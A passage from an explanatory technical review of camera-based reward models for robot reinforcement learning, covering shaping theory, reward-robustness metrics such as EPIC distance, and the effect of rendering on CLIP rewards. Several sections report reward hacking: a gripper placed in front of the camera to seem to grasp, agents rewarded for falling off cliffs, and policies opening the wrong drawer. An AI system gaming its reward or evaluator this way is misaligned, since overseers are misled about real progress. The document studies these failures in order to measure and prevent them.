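But because the shaping terms add up to the same total for every policy, they cannot define the task, and a separate reward has to distinguish success from failure. On a real robot, this reward often comes from a success detector that uses the same camera images, and the guarantee does not cover the detector's errors. If the designer leaves out the separate reward and keeps the final potential, the undiscounted total is $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. From a given starting state, the total then depends only on the last image's score, so the robot again does best by leaving the cup under the lamp.

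The guarantee also weakens when the image doesn't show the full state, because the theorem assumes the learner knows it. If the camera can't see into a drawer, for example, the sums still cancel, but the shaping gives no reward for putting the cup inside. A robot acting on the same image also can't tell whether it has succeeded.

Learning can be harder still when the reward camera is separate from the robot's own camera. Sunlight that reaches only the reward camera might raise the potential and lower it a minute later. The two changes cancel in the total reward, but the robot cannot connect them, and with limited data it may attribute the increase to whatever action it took just before the sun came out. The theorem concerns the best policy, which a robot may not find in the time available.

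### Predicted Reward Fine-tuning

*Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards* (Wang, Fang and Hager, 2024) bases a method, Predicted Reward Fine-tuning, on the question of how close real distortions come to the harmless form $kr+b$. In a simulator that supplies the true reward, a small convolutional network learns to predict that reward from the image and the robot's action, while the policy learns its task. The method then freezes the reward network, changes the scene's appearance, and continues training the policy on predicted rewards alone. Formally, only the appearance changes.

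They first collected states from a trained policy for a simulated walking figure, then compared the rewards predicted for those states with the normal background and with a busy video behind the figure. The video made the predictions less accurate and more conservative, but on average they still rose with the true reward, roughly along a line $\hat r=kr+b$ with positive $k$. But the line describes only the average relation. A state like the cup under the lamp would lie far above it, and a policy could exploit that state even if the line fitted the others well.

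Wang and colleagues gave two further reasons to expect the method to work. One is that a policy's mistakes accumulate: a wrong action leads to an unfamiliar state, where the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. The other concerns the learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;r)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t\mid s_t]\Big].$$

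The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how varied the policy's choices are in a state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An earlier theorem by Eysenbach and Levine shows that for $\alpha=1$, and under some technical conditions, maximising this objective also raises a lower bound on the return under a whole set of other rewards $\tilde r$. The set contains every $\tilde r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\int \exp\big(r(s_t,a')-\tilde r(s_t,a')\big)\,da'\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

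Here $r$ is the reward used in training, and we hope the true reward is one of the $\tilde r$. The exponential grows quickly where the training reward is too high, because $r-\tilde r$ is positive, and shrinks where it is too low. The set therefore allows large underestimates but only limited overestimates. The theorem explains why training might still work with a flawed reward, but it does not guarantee that the true reward stays inside the set after a given change of background.

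The researchers tested six simulated tasks with video backgrounds at two levels of difficulty. They started from policies trained with SVEA, a method that blends random photographs into the training images. The table shows the average true reward per episode on the hard backgrounds, with standard deviations.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole balance | 303 ± 64 | 860 ± 198 |
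| Cartpole swing-up | 376 ± 70 | 510 ± 289 |
| Finger spin | 151 ± 118 | 193 ± 115 |
| Walker stand | 849 ± 64 | 904 ± 47 |
| Walker walk | 377 ± 172 | 560 ± 114 |
| Walker run | 171 ± 40 | 154 ± 45 |

Balancing a pole on a cart improved most, from 303 to 860. Walker run fell from 171 to 154. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward errors there were too large for the rewards to guide learning, but the drop is much smaller than the spread, so it could also be due to chance. Across both levels of difficulty, the method had a higher average than the other four methods in 10 of 12 cases.

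A second benchmark varied the background, colours and camera position together, at intensities from 0.1 to 0.5. Fine-tuning for 50,000 steps helped most at 0.4, where it raised the average reward by about 70 percent. It helped less at low intensities, where the original policy already did well, and at 0.5, where the predicted rewards became less accurate. All these simulated tasks run for a fixed number of steps, so they could not test the harm a constant offset in the reward does when episodes end early.

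The researchers also moved a policy from simulation to a real UR-5 robot arm, which had to bring its gripper within 5 cm of a red disc on a table. Before fine-tuning, one typical failure was to push the gripper to the edge of the table wherever the disc was. Over 25 real episodes, the SVEA policy succeeded 13 times (52 percent) and the policy fine-tuned on predicted rewards succeeded 17 times (68 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. Policy adaptation during deployment, which adjusts the image encoder without using rewards, succeeded in 48 percent.

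The simulated results are good evidence that a reward can stay useful when the images it scores change considerably. But each reward network learned a single task from the simulator's true reward, which is much easier than scoring any task from a written instruction. Wang and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can be worse than leaving the policy unchanged when the shift is large, and they leave open how to detect such cases.

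### Training seeks out overrated states

The walking-figure comparison used states from a policy that had not yet trained on the distorted rewards. Once training starts, the robot visits different states and favours the ones the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model is off by 0.01 on 990 recorded frames and by 0.5 on the other ten. Its average error is only about 0.015, but if those ten frames show the cup under the lamp, the robot may learn to produce that scene every time. Any measure that compares two reward functions on recorded data has to allow for this change in the states the robot visits.

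An overrated outcome can become more common even if it is never rated best. Luo and colleagues derive a rule for this from a common form of training that maximises reward while penalising distance from the initial policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\tau$ is a complete attempt at the task, the best policy is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Each attempt's probability rises or falls according to its reward. If a strong penalty keeps the policy from changing much, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all the attempts it can replace.

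In a version of the cup example with milder glare, the reward under the lamp rises from 0.2 to only 0.5. The shelf still has the highest reward, 0.6, and the reward near the shelf is still 0.4. If the untrained robot leaves the cup on the shelf in 10 percent of attempts, near it in 60 percent and under the lamp in 30 percent, the average reward is $0.06+0.24+0.15=0.45$. The rewards on the shelf and under the lamp are both above this average, so at first the robot leaves the cup in those two places more often. It leaves the cup near the shelf less often, even though that is a better result than under the lamp. An engineer who tracks only the success rate would miss this, because the success rate rises as the cup ends up on the shelf more often.

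### How policies have exploited visual rewards

Policies have exploited image-based rewards for years, but most of the documented cases were not caused by a change in appearance. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of video clips, and a reward model learned from their choices. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The flat image hid the distance between the gripper and the object, and the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick lines that helped people judge depth. The rendering had not changed when the error arose, so the cause was missing information in the image, as with the closed drawer.

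Reward errors can also come from relying on a cue that works only in the training scenes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward network for a small grid world that closely matched the true reward on its training data but computed something different from the images. In a new version of the world, the network would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of zero. The new version changed what was in the scene, so this was not a pure appearance shift either. A network that had learned to reward a certain patch of colour could fail in the same way under different lighting.

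Learned rewards can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models alongside a policy, froze them, and then used them to train new policies from scratch. On a simulated running robot, training the original policy for longer improved it but made the frozen reward less effective for training new ones. They suspect that the reward model had learned mostly from good behaviour, with little data from the clumsy early stages that every new policy goes through. In a simpler grid world, they found falsely high rewards in areas the original policy had rarely visited. Averaging five reward networks reduced these errors.

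Appearance did not cause those failures, since the models received the state directly instead of images. The result still matters for cameras because images rendered in an unfamiliar way also fall outside a network's training data, and a reward model that trained one good policy may fail to train the next.

Errors that reward failure seem to do more damage than errors that miss success. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three game-like environments using two visual rewards, which came from models that match images or video to text. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received reward even for falling off cliffs. Across the three environments, agents trained with the two rewards scored on average 49 and 41 percent lower than agents rewarded only for exploring.

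Huang and colleagues compared missing rewards with false ones by adding planned mistakes to an otherwise correct artificial reward. Removing some of the correct rewards hurt learning less than scattering small false ones over the map. This comparison depends on the number and size of each kind of mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the effect of false rewards because true ones were very rare.

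They trace the false rewards to the similarity score, which stayed high when they reversed a clip, negated the instruction or cut off half of a two-part task. They blame appearance for a different error. In Minigrid, a world of plain coloured shapes, the models often failed to reward agents that had reached the goal, probably because such images differ so much from the training data.

Recent models also make both kinds of error on real robots. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, gave a robot only 2 out of 5 after it had pulled a drawer open as instructed. *MARVL* (2026) comes closest to attributing exploitation to appearance. It argues that irrelevant visual factors easily distort rewards based on image embeddings, which exposes agents to reward hacking, where the learned reward rises without real progress on the task.

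Agents do not always exploit reward errors, however. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents were trained purely on visual rewards, and their true reward also rose. They showed no reward hacking within the training budget, though longer training might have produced it.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the most detailed recent case, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened only the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Training on the success score from *Robometer*, a reward model, raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, a change small enough to be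 chance. Training on a second reward model, *RoboReward*, also raised both rates.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, *Robometer* scored the success higher 85 percent of the time, but in most failures the robot achieved very little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54 percent, barely above chance. Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, both above the 0.32 average for all attempts, so the rule above predicts that both outcomes will become more common.

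The researchers then kept the images fixed and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the top drawer scored about the same as before. *Robometer*'s scores therefore depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named, which rules out appearance as the main cause.

A fix to the reward scores supports this explanation. After each attempt, the researchers moved the objects not named in the instruction back to their starting positions in the simulator, re-rendered the frames and scored them. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and barely changed the wrong-drawer rate. Re-rendering the scene without moving anything back did not help.

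Policies trained in simulation on *Robometer*'s score also opened the wrong drawer on a real robot, in 24.2 percent of 120 trials, compared with 8.3 percent for the initial policy and 10 percent for policies trained on true completion. These trials did not use the reward model, so the policies must have learned the behaviour from simulated images.

Luo and colleagues also ran *Robometer* on videos of the initial policy's real trials, where appearance may have affected the scores. Successes averaged 0.34 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.59, whereas in simulation successes had scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer attempts. According to the rule, continuing to learn from these real scores would have pulled the robot even more strongly towards the wrong drawer. But the averages cover only 13 successes and 10 wrong-drawer attempts, and the robot's movements differed from those in simulation. Measuring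 how much of the reversal came from the images would require recreating the real attempts in the simulator, state by state, and scoring both versions.

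## How is a reward model's sensitivity to appearance measured?

A paired test shows a reward model the same states in two appearances and compares the scores.

1. Choose a set of states or recorded trajectories, including failures and half-finished attempts.
2. Choose one factor to change, such as the lamp, and leave everything else alone.
3. Make two images of every state $s_i$, one in each appearance.
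4. Score both images with the same instruction and settings. This gives a clean reward $x_i=r(\psi_A(s_i))$ and an altered reward $y_i=r(\psi_B(s_i))$.
5. Compare the two lists.

Some models give slightly different answers to identical images, so scoring the clean images twice also helps. Liang and colleagues made a similar comparison in their benchmark of 27 evaluators. Swapping the main camera changed evaluators' judgements of whether the task was advancing, and did so more often than rerunning the same input. Without the rerun, random variation could have explained the changes.

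Robustness tests for policies also change how a scene appears, but they don't give matched rewards for the same state. *M-WAM* (2026), a study of robot policies, starts each version of an episode from the same state, then raises the cameras by 5 cm or darkens the images. Because the policy acts on those images, the robot may be in a different state after its first action, leaving no matching pair of states to score from then on.

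### Making the pairs

A simulator gives the cleanest image pairs because the renderer can draw exactly the same state with another lamp, material or camera. But both images are synthetic, so the model might respond differently to a real lamp.

Researchers can test a reward model on real images by editing recorded video. *RARM* (2026) describes a model that estimates progress by comparing a video with a reference demonstration. Its developers took video of one successful real-robot run, added glare spots, a green tint, a black box or a perspective warp, and estimated progress again. These edits keep the motion fixed but only imitate a change in the room. A real lamp casts shadows that move with the arm, and a camera in a new place shows surfaces that a warped image can't. The black box also hides part of the scene, so it may remove evidence of progress as well as change appearance.

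Two cameras can film one real execution simultaneously, but they usually differ in position, lens and colour processing all at once, and one may show something the other doesn't. Liang and colleagues labelled every view in their benchmark by whether it showed enough to judge the task, and more than a third did not. Their paired comparison deliberately matches these views with ones that do, so it measures the effect of missing evidence. A test of appearance alone should keep only the pairs in which both views show enough.

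To measure how real lighting affects the reward, researchers can change the lamps and have the robot replay a recorded motion. The arm follows nearly the same path, but an object it moves, such as a cup, may slip or land a centimetre away. If so, some of the change in reward is correct because the outcome differs. Replaying the motion twice under the original lighting shows how much the reward varies between replays when the lighting stays the same. Still scenes are easier to test, because researchers can park the arm, photograph the scene, change the lamps and photograph it again.

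*RoboSnap* (2026), another study of policies, shows how to change one thing at a time in a real room. The researchers separately turned off the room light, covered the table with a cloth and moved the camera. They also moved the object by about 10 cm, added clutter and changed the arm's starting pose. These last three changes alter the state, so they don't belong in a test of appearance.

Matching a simulated scene to a real room takes more work, because someone has to measure where every object was and rebuild the scene in the simulator. Light, lens, materials and noise then all change together, so the comparison measures their combined effect on the reward but cannot separate the effect of each.

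### Comparing the two lists

Suppose five frames show a robot moving a cup to a shelf, with clean rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The true reward rises with each frame, and only the last frame shows the finished task.

The simplest measure is the relative change in mean reward,

$$100\times\frac{\bar y-\bar x}{|\bar x|}\ \text{percent},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average clean and altered rewards. Increases in some frames can cancel decreases in others, and the percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 is 20 percent. If 10 is added to every reward, the same drop is about 1 percent. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, which introduces a reward model called DiTaR, uses this measure to compare models with very different scales, including VIPER's log-probabilities and a progress score. Some of the differences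 it reports could therefore come from the scales.

Pairwise accuracy ignores the scale. With $R_i$ for the true reward of state $i$, it is

$$\frac{\#\{(i,j):R_i>R_j\ \text{and}\ y_i>y_j\}}{\#\{(i,j):R_i>R_j\}},$$

the share of pairs in which the better state gets the higher reward. Computing it for the clean rewards as well shows how much accuracy the new appearance costs. Krack and colleagues report accuracy separately for small and large differences in true reward, which is useful because nearly equal states are hard to rank. However, they picked the best-performing camera setup and prompt for each task, so their figures don't show how much accuracy depends on the camera.

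Kendall's tau is a rank correlation. For two lists of $n$ rewards, it is

$$\tau_K=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that the lists put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The denominator is the total number of pairs.

Here, Kendall's tau compares the order of a model's rewards on the altered frames with their order on the clean ones. Five frames make ten pairs. If a change of light swaps the order of the last two frames, nine pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is $(9-1)/10=0.8$. A model that wrongly gives the cup under the lamp a higher reward in both appearances can still score 1, so its rewards must also be compared with the true rewards.

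Models with only a few possible scores produce many ties. In the formula above, a tied pair adds to neither $C$ nor $D$. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### EPIC distance

Rankings ignore how far apart the rewards are, which matters when a robot must choose between a safe option and a gamble. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that keeps this information but ignores changes that leave the best policy alone. They call it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its first stage removes potential-based shaping by rewriting each reward as

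$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Any potential that someone added to the reward cancels out of this expression. The second stage takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$, which measures how closely two lists follow a straight line, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_1),C(R_2)\big)}{2}}.$$

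The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by a positive scale factor, an offset or shaping, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

Many image rewards depend only on the state in which the robot arrives. Rocamonde and colleagues show that the first stage then merely subtracts the average reward, which doesn't affect the correlation. So $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of rewards. For a goal task, where the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, the correlation between a learned reward $r$ and the true reward becomes

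$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}}\;\big(\bar r_{\text{goal}}-\bar r_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where $p$ is the share of goal states in the test set. People only have to label each state as goal or not goal. If the last of the five frames is the goal, the clean rewards are at a distance of 0.38 from the true reward, and swapping the last two raises this to 0.57.

This shortcut can't be used for models that score the step from one image to the next. For these models, EPIC's first stage combines states at random, so the cup may be on the table in one image and on the shelf in the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward is inaccurate on such inputs because they lie outside its training data.

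Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a robot loses by training on the wrong reward function. The loss is at most

$$\frac{16K\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\|R\|_2$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$ grows when the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the test set. The limit is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, two policies can differ by at most 100 in total reward. Treating the clean frames as the true reward and the swapped frames as the learned one gives a limit of about 205 even for the smallest possible $K$, so it rules nothing out. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC can guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

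The choice of test states can matter more than the formula. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot in a maze, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on states from an expert policy, 0.017 on states from random actions and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage averaged a return of about −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward. A learned visual reward that is too high when a lamp causes glare has the same kind of error, and a test set of successful demonstrations could easily miss it.

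### When the number itself matters

EPIC ignores constant offsets because its theory assumes tasks that never end. In tasks with early endings or fixed cut-offs, an offset can change what the robot learns. For a success cut-off $c$, the false-positive rate is

$$\text{FPR}(c)=\frac{\#\{\text{failures with reward}\ge c\}}{\#\{\text{failures}\}}.$$

The tester should choose $c$ on clean images and keep it for the altered ones, as the robot's program would. Liang and colleagues instead measure how often failures reach the median score of completed attempts at the same task. This works for ranking attempts, but the median moves with the scores, so using it as the cut-off would hide an offset. The *Robometer* tests by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also treat failure as the "positive" result. Their true-positive rate is the share of failures the model catches, so the false-positive rate defined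 here is 1 minus that number.

The table shows the measures for three altered versions of the five frames. Unfinished frames count as failures. With a cut-off of 0.8, only the finished frame passes in the clean version.

| Measure | All halved | 0.1 added to all | Last two swapped | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean | −50% | +20% | 0% | Has the overall level moved? |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% | 90% | Do better states get higher rewards? |
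| Kendall's tau with clean rewards | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Has the order changed? |
| EPIC distance from clean rewards | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | Has more changed than scale, offset or shaping? |
| False-positive rate at 0.8 | 0% | 25% | 25% | Do unfinished frames count as success? |
| Finished frame passes 0.8 | no | yes | no | Does real success still count? |

The version whose mean doesn't change at all is the one that teaches the robot to stop just before the shelf.

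If the reward is a probability, calibration error measures whether it matches how often the event happens. The tester sorts predictions into bins and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{observed frequency}_b-\text{average prediction}_b|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. If a model gives 100 attempts a success probability of 0.9 and 90 succeed, the error is 0. If dim light halves the predictions, the error is 0.45. Krack and colleagues apply the idea to pairs, converting the difference between two scores into a probability that one state is better. After they fitted one scaling constant, the error was 0.043, and a more flexible fit reduced it to 0.001. For a paired test, the fit should use clean images only, since refitting on the altered images would hide the shift.

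Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from five videos contain much less information than a thousand independent scenes. Error bars for any measure should therefore come from resampling whole videos.

### Checking that the reward still follows the task

A reward model can be insensitive to appearance and still be useless. A model that returned 0.5 for every image, for example, would never react to a change in lighting. A reward that only counted seconds would be just as steady, and it would also rise smoothly through every successful video. Liang and colleagues included such a clock in their benchmark. One popular measure is value-order correlation, which *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for data on bad behaviour, describes as the rank correlation between predicted values and the time order of frames in expert videos. The clock scored 1.000 on this measure,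 higher than any real evaluator, but zero at ranking finished attempts and at detecting lost progress.

*RARM*'s estimates stayed close to a straight line under all four video edits, but a model that tracked only elapsed time would also pass that test. A model can do well on this kind of test and still miss many failures. *FLORA*'s (2026) reward model scored 99.6 out of 100 on value-order correlation for unfamiliar videos but caught only 53.3 percent of failing steps on a separate test, where no competing model caught more than 11.7 percent.

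A robustness test therefore needs a second half that changes the task and leaves the appearance alone. The DiTaR researchers built such a test from expert videos. In the first half, they change the lighting or camera but not the execution, so a good reward should barely change. In the second, they leave each frame unchanged but scramble the order by shuffling neighbouring frames, moving frames by up to two places or rearranging whole chunks, and the reward should fall. They also repeat frames, so every frame still comes from an expert but the task stops advancing. VIPER's average reward rose in that test. In another version, they scramble only the middle third and check whether the reward falls only there.

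Scrambling a video's frames doesn't work for a reward that scores each image separately, as CLIP's does, because the average score is the same in any order. Scrambled videos also contain impossible jumps, which a model might detect without understanding the task. Liang and colleagues note, about training on reversed videos, that a dropped cup falls forward in time.

Real failures make a better control. The benchmark by Liang and colleagues includes attempts in which robots wipe with an empty gripper, put an object in the wrong place or undo a finished step. It pairs these with successful attempts and specifies only which should score higher, so it can test models that use different scales. *Position* uses human scores for each attempt, for example from 0 for failure to 100 for success, and compares the resulting ranking with the reward model's. This can identify attempts in which the robot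 delivers the object but knocks over a bowl on the way. Running either control in both appearances would show whether a new lamp makes failures harder to recognise.

One could also divide the average size of the appearance effect, $|y_i-x_i|$, by the reward gap between success and failure. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale's zero or units. In the wrong-drawer experiment, *Robometer*'s scores for success were on average only 0.03 higher than its scores for opening the wrong drawer. If a change in lighting raised the wrong-drawer scores by 0.05 and left the success scores unchanged, opening the wrong drawer would score higher on average than success, even though 0.05 looks small on a scale from 0 to 1.

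### Suppressing texture, colour or shape

A paired test can also help identify which visual cue a reward depends on. Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time to test image classifiers, and the same edits work on robot videos. The tester smooths the texture, converts the frames to greyscale or shuffles square patches, then scores the original and edited frames. For reward models, the tester can measure pairwise accuracy instead of classification accuracy. Guessing gives 50 percent, so a fall from 90 to 70 percent means the model has lost half of its advantage over chance.

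The edits need new settings for robot images. Burgert and colleagues tested a filter 11 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide, about 5 percent of the width. On VIPER's 64-pixel frames, the same filter would cover 17 percent of the width and might erase the gripper. The type of filter also matters because, by their measures, Gaussian blur kept only 66 percent of the shape information, compared with 80 percent for the bilateral filter.

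A large drop after patch shuffling may show only that the reward depends on where the objects are, as it should. For video models, the tester should shuffle every frame the same way, because a different arrangement in each frame would also destroy the motion. Converting images to greyscale can also remove information the reward should use, such as the cup's colour when the instruction is to fetch the red cup.

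### Training a policy on the reward

Scoring fixed images can't show where a robot will go once it starts to maximise the reward. To find out, researchers can train one policy on rewards from clean images and another on rewards from altered images, then evaluate both with the true reward. Only the reward model should receive the altered images, or they will impair the policy's own vision as well. Krack and colleagues' set-up suits this test because their policies received object positions instead of images.

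Training policies on a reward model can show whether it is good enough to learn from, which its distance from human labels may not predict. Rocamonde and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between human labels and four CLIP models of increasing size on a kneeling task. The distance fell steadily with size, but policies trained on the three smaller models never learned to kneel, while those trained on the largest succeeded every time.

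But a successful policy doesn't prove that the reward is right, as Zhang and colleagues caution. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward still ranks A first but puts C above B. The robot goes to A with either ranking, so the error appears only when something blocks A. A policy can also fail because the learning algorithm failed, even though the reward was correct.

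Other parts of the training can also hide a bad reward. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward teaches balancing, even a constant one. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early ending for this reason. In the DiTaR experiments, agents also received a sparse reward from the simulator and a bonus for exploring. With those two rewards alone, agents succeeded in 57 percent of trials on one of the two benchmarks.

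Training policies is also slow. For five simple rewards and a point moving along a line, Gleave and colleagues computed all the EPIC distances in 17 seconds, while training the policies took over four hours. Rocamonde and colleagues trained each humanoid policy for 10 million steps, and a test of appearance would repeat that training with several random seeds for every change of light or camera. It is faster to run the paired test first and train policies only for the changes that affect the rewards most. The states those policies visit can then be used in another paired test, which may reveal scenes that the reward model scores too highly and that were missing from the original recordings.

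## How much does realistic rendering improve a pretrained model's reward?

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues changed how a simulator rendered a task, trained new policies with CLIP as the only source of reward, and compared the results. They conjectured that more realistic images would give better rewards. Koussios, Li and colleagues note in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the policies received the simulator's state instead of images. A new rendering could therefore affect the policies only through the reward.

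### MountainCar and CartPole

In MountainCar, a standard toy task, an underpowered car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The usual drawing shows little more than a curved line, a small car and the flag. Rocamonde and colleagues made a second version with textures on the mountain and the car to make it look more like the task description, "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag".

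They then plotted the reward against the car's position. With the plain drawing, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was so uneven before that point that it gave a learner little guidance. No policy trained on it succeeded. With textures and a correction called goal-baseline regularisation, the reward rose towards the flag in roughly the shape of the hill. Policies trained on the textured version succeeded 100 percent of the time for most strengths of the correction.

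CartPole's drawing is just as plain, yet the reward was highest when the pole stood upright, and policies again succeeded 100 percent of the time. This is possibly because the CartPole prompt, "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", describes simple geometry that a plain drawing shows well. The MountainCar prompt mentions a mountain, and a curved line doesn't look much like one. The textures may have helped because they made the picture match the prompt, which is not quite the same as making it realistic.

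### What goal-baseline regularisation removes

Goal-baseline regularisation is the two-sentence correction to the CLIP reward described earlier, here with "a car in the mountain" as the neutral sentence. With $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ again standing for the image and goal vectors, let $\mathbf{p}$ be the point nearest to $\mathbf{v}$ on the line through the two sentences' vectors, and let $\mathbf{w}=\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{p}$. The regularised reward then splits into two parts:

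$$1-\tfrac12\|\alpha\mathbf{p}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{g}\|^2=1-\tfrac12\|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{g}\|^2-\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\|\mathbf{w}\|^2 .$$

The first squared distance measures how far the image is from the goal along the line. The second measures everything else in the picture, and raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gradually removes this second term.

For example, suppose dimmer light lowers the image's match with both sentences equally, from 0.30 to 0.25. The image's position along the line depends only on the difference between the two matches, so it doesn't change. The plain CLIP reward falls by 0.05, but the regularised reward falls by only 0.0125 at $\alpha=0.5$ and doesn't change at $\alpha=1$. If the two sentences' vectors have a cosine of 0.9, moving along the line from the neutral sentence to the goal raises the reward by 0.1, so a drop of 0.05 is large enough to matter. The correction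 does not help when a change in the image's appearance affects its match with one sentence more than the other. For example, a shadow might make a standing figure look as if it were kneeling.

The correction helped in only some of the experiments. It made little difference in CartPole and did not fix the poor rewards in the plain MountainCar. In a harder task, where a simulated humanoid had to kneel, it brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially for small CLIP models. For three other poses that the humanoid had failed to learn, a mild correction changed little and a strong one made the results worse.

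In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 with a newer image encoder and a simulated arm that picks up a cube. Higher values mostly stretched the rewards over a wider range. The curves nearly coincided once they rescaled them, so the correction was close to the harmless form $kr+b$ and filtered out little. This may be because the scene's appearance stayed fixed within each episode, leaving little irrelevant variation to remove.

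### The kneeling humanoid

The humanoid is a jointed figure in the MuJoCo simulator. Rocamonde and colleagues gave its body and the background more realistic colours. They also replaced a camera that followed the figure with a fixed one that pointed slightly down at it. To find out which change mattered, they trained policies to kneel under three of the four combinations of colours and camera.

| Colours and background | Camera | Successful attempts |
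|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| More realistic | Original | 91% |
| More realistic | New | 100% |
| Original | New | not tested |

A person watched 100 attempts by the trained policy, each 100 steps long. An attempt counted as a success if the figure knelt for at least half the steps, with both knees on the floor and without losing its balance.

The new colours raised success by 55 percentage points, but they changed both the body and the background, and probably the contrast between them. The figure may have stood out better from the floor, which could help even in an unrealistic image. The experiment also left out the fourth combination, a better camera with the original colours, so it is unclear whether changing only the camera would have produced much of the same gain.

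The 100 attempts came from one selected policy, so they provide little evidence of how a second training run would turn out. For the main results, the researchers ran four random seeds per task and evaluated the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. A poor reward can therefore both train the policy badly and lead the researchers to evaluate the wrong version of it.

One of the researchers rated the attempts, and the team acknowledges that its protocol was basic and might be biased. A little leniency could explain the gap between 91 and 100 percent, but hardly the gap between 36 and 91. Koussios and colleagues left the humanoid out of their experiments because judging it this way is subjective.

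Kneeling was the only pose with such a comparison. With both improvements, the humanoid also learned to stand, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, each with 100 percent success. It put its hands on its hips in 64 percent of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the simulated figure's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. Better rendering would not change the shape of the feet, and it might not help CLIP recognize crossed arms.

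*Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (2024), from another group, reran the CLIP reward on a humanoid and found that, for standing, it performed about as well as the simulator's true reward. This result supports using CLIP as a reward but does not test how much the rendering contributed.

Part of the camera's benefit may come from showing body parts that would otherwise be hidden, which realistic textures can't do. *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (Cachet, Dance and Sigaud, 2024) averaged scores from several viewpoints of a humanoid, which ruled out poses that looked right from one side but were clearly wrong from another.

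### Four sizes of CLIP

Rocamonde and colleagues tried four CLIP models on the kneeling task, with two seeds for each. Only ViT-bigG-14, the largest public CLIP model at the time, led to any success, even though EPIC distance had improved smoothly with model size.

EPIC distance may have failed to predict the jump because the researchers took the labelled images from policies trained on the largest model, so the images showed only the poses those policies visited. A smaller model might overrate an odd pose missing from those images, and a policy trained on that model would be rewarded for finding it.

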